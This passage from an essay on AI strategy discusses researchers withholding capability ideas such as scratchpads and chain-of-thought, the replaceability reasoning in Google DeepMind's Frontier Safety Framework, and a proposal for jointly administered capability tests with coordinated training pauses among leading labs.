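Some researchers do hold back. In a comment on Ngo's post, a member of the research group ACS recalls discussing in early 2023 how language models could benefit from a scratchpad and how obvious harnesses were. The group published none of this because it would have helped capabilities. LangChain was already public and AutoGPT appeared that spring, so withholding the ideas probably delayed very little. The group later had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and the commenter complains that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take.

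Ngo gives a more encouraging example. He understands that a researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in writing before it answers, more than a year before it became mainstream. Janus was concerned about speeding up AI and did not publicise it widely. If that is right, the argument that someone else would have published it would have been correct, but would have left out Janus's lead of more than a year.

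Replaceability also appears in company policy. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted in the reply to Ngo, says that releasing a model probably adds little risk if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every company follows the same rule, one careless release makes it easier for the others to justify their own.

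Ngo accuses the field of treating a US-China race as the default, which makes trust look naive. The reply to Ngo points out that the United States and the Soviet Union went through the Cuban missile crisis before they signed a treaty in 1963. Rather than rely on trust, it proposes that the leading labs jointly maintain a set of capability tests under independent administration, and that they all stop training much stronger models once a model passes an agreed threshold. They would resume only after meeting safety conditions set in advance. The agreement would also need some way to restrain labs that refused to join. It would depend on tests that competing companies all trust, which a company cannot easily supply by itself.
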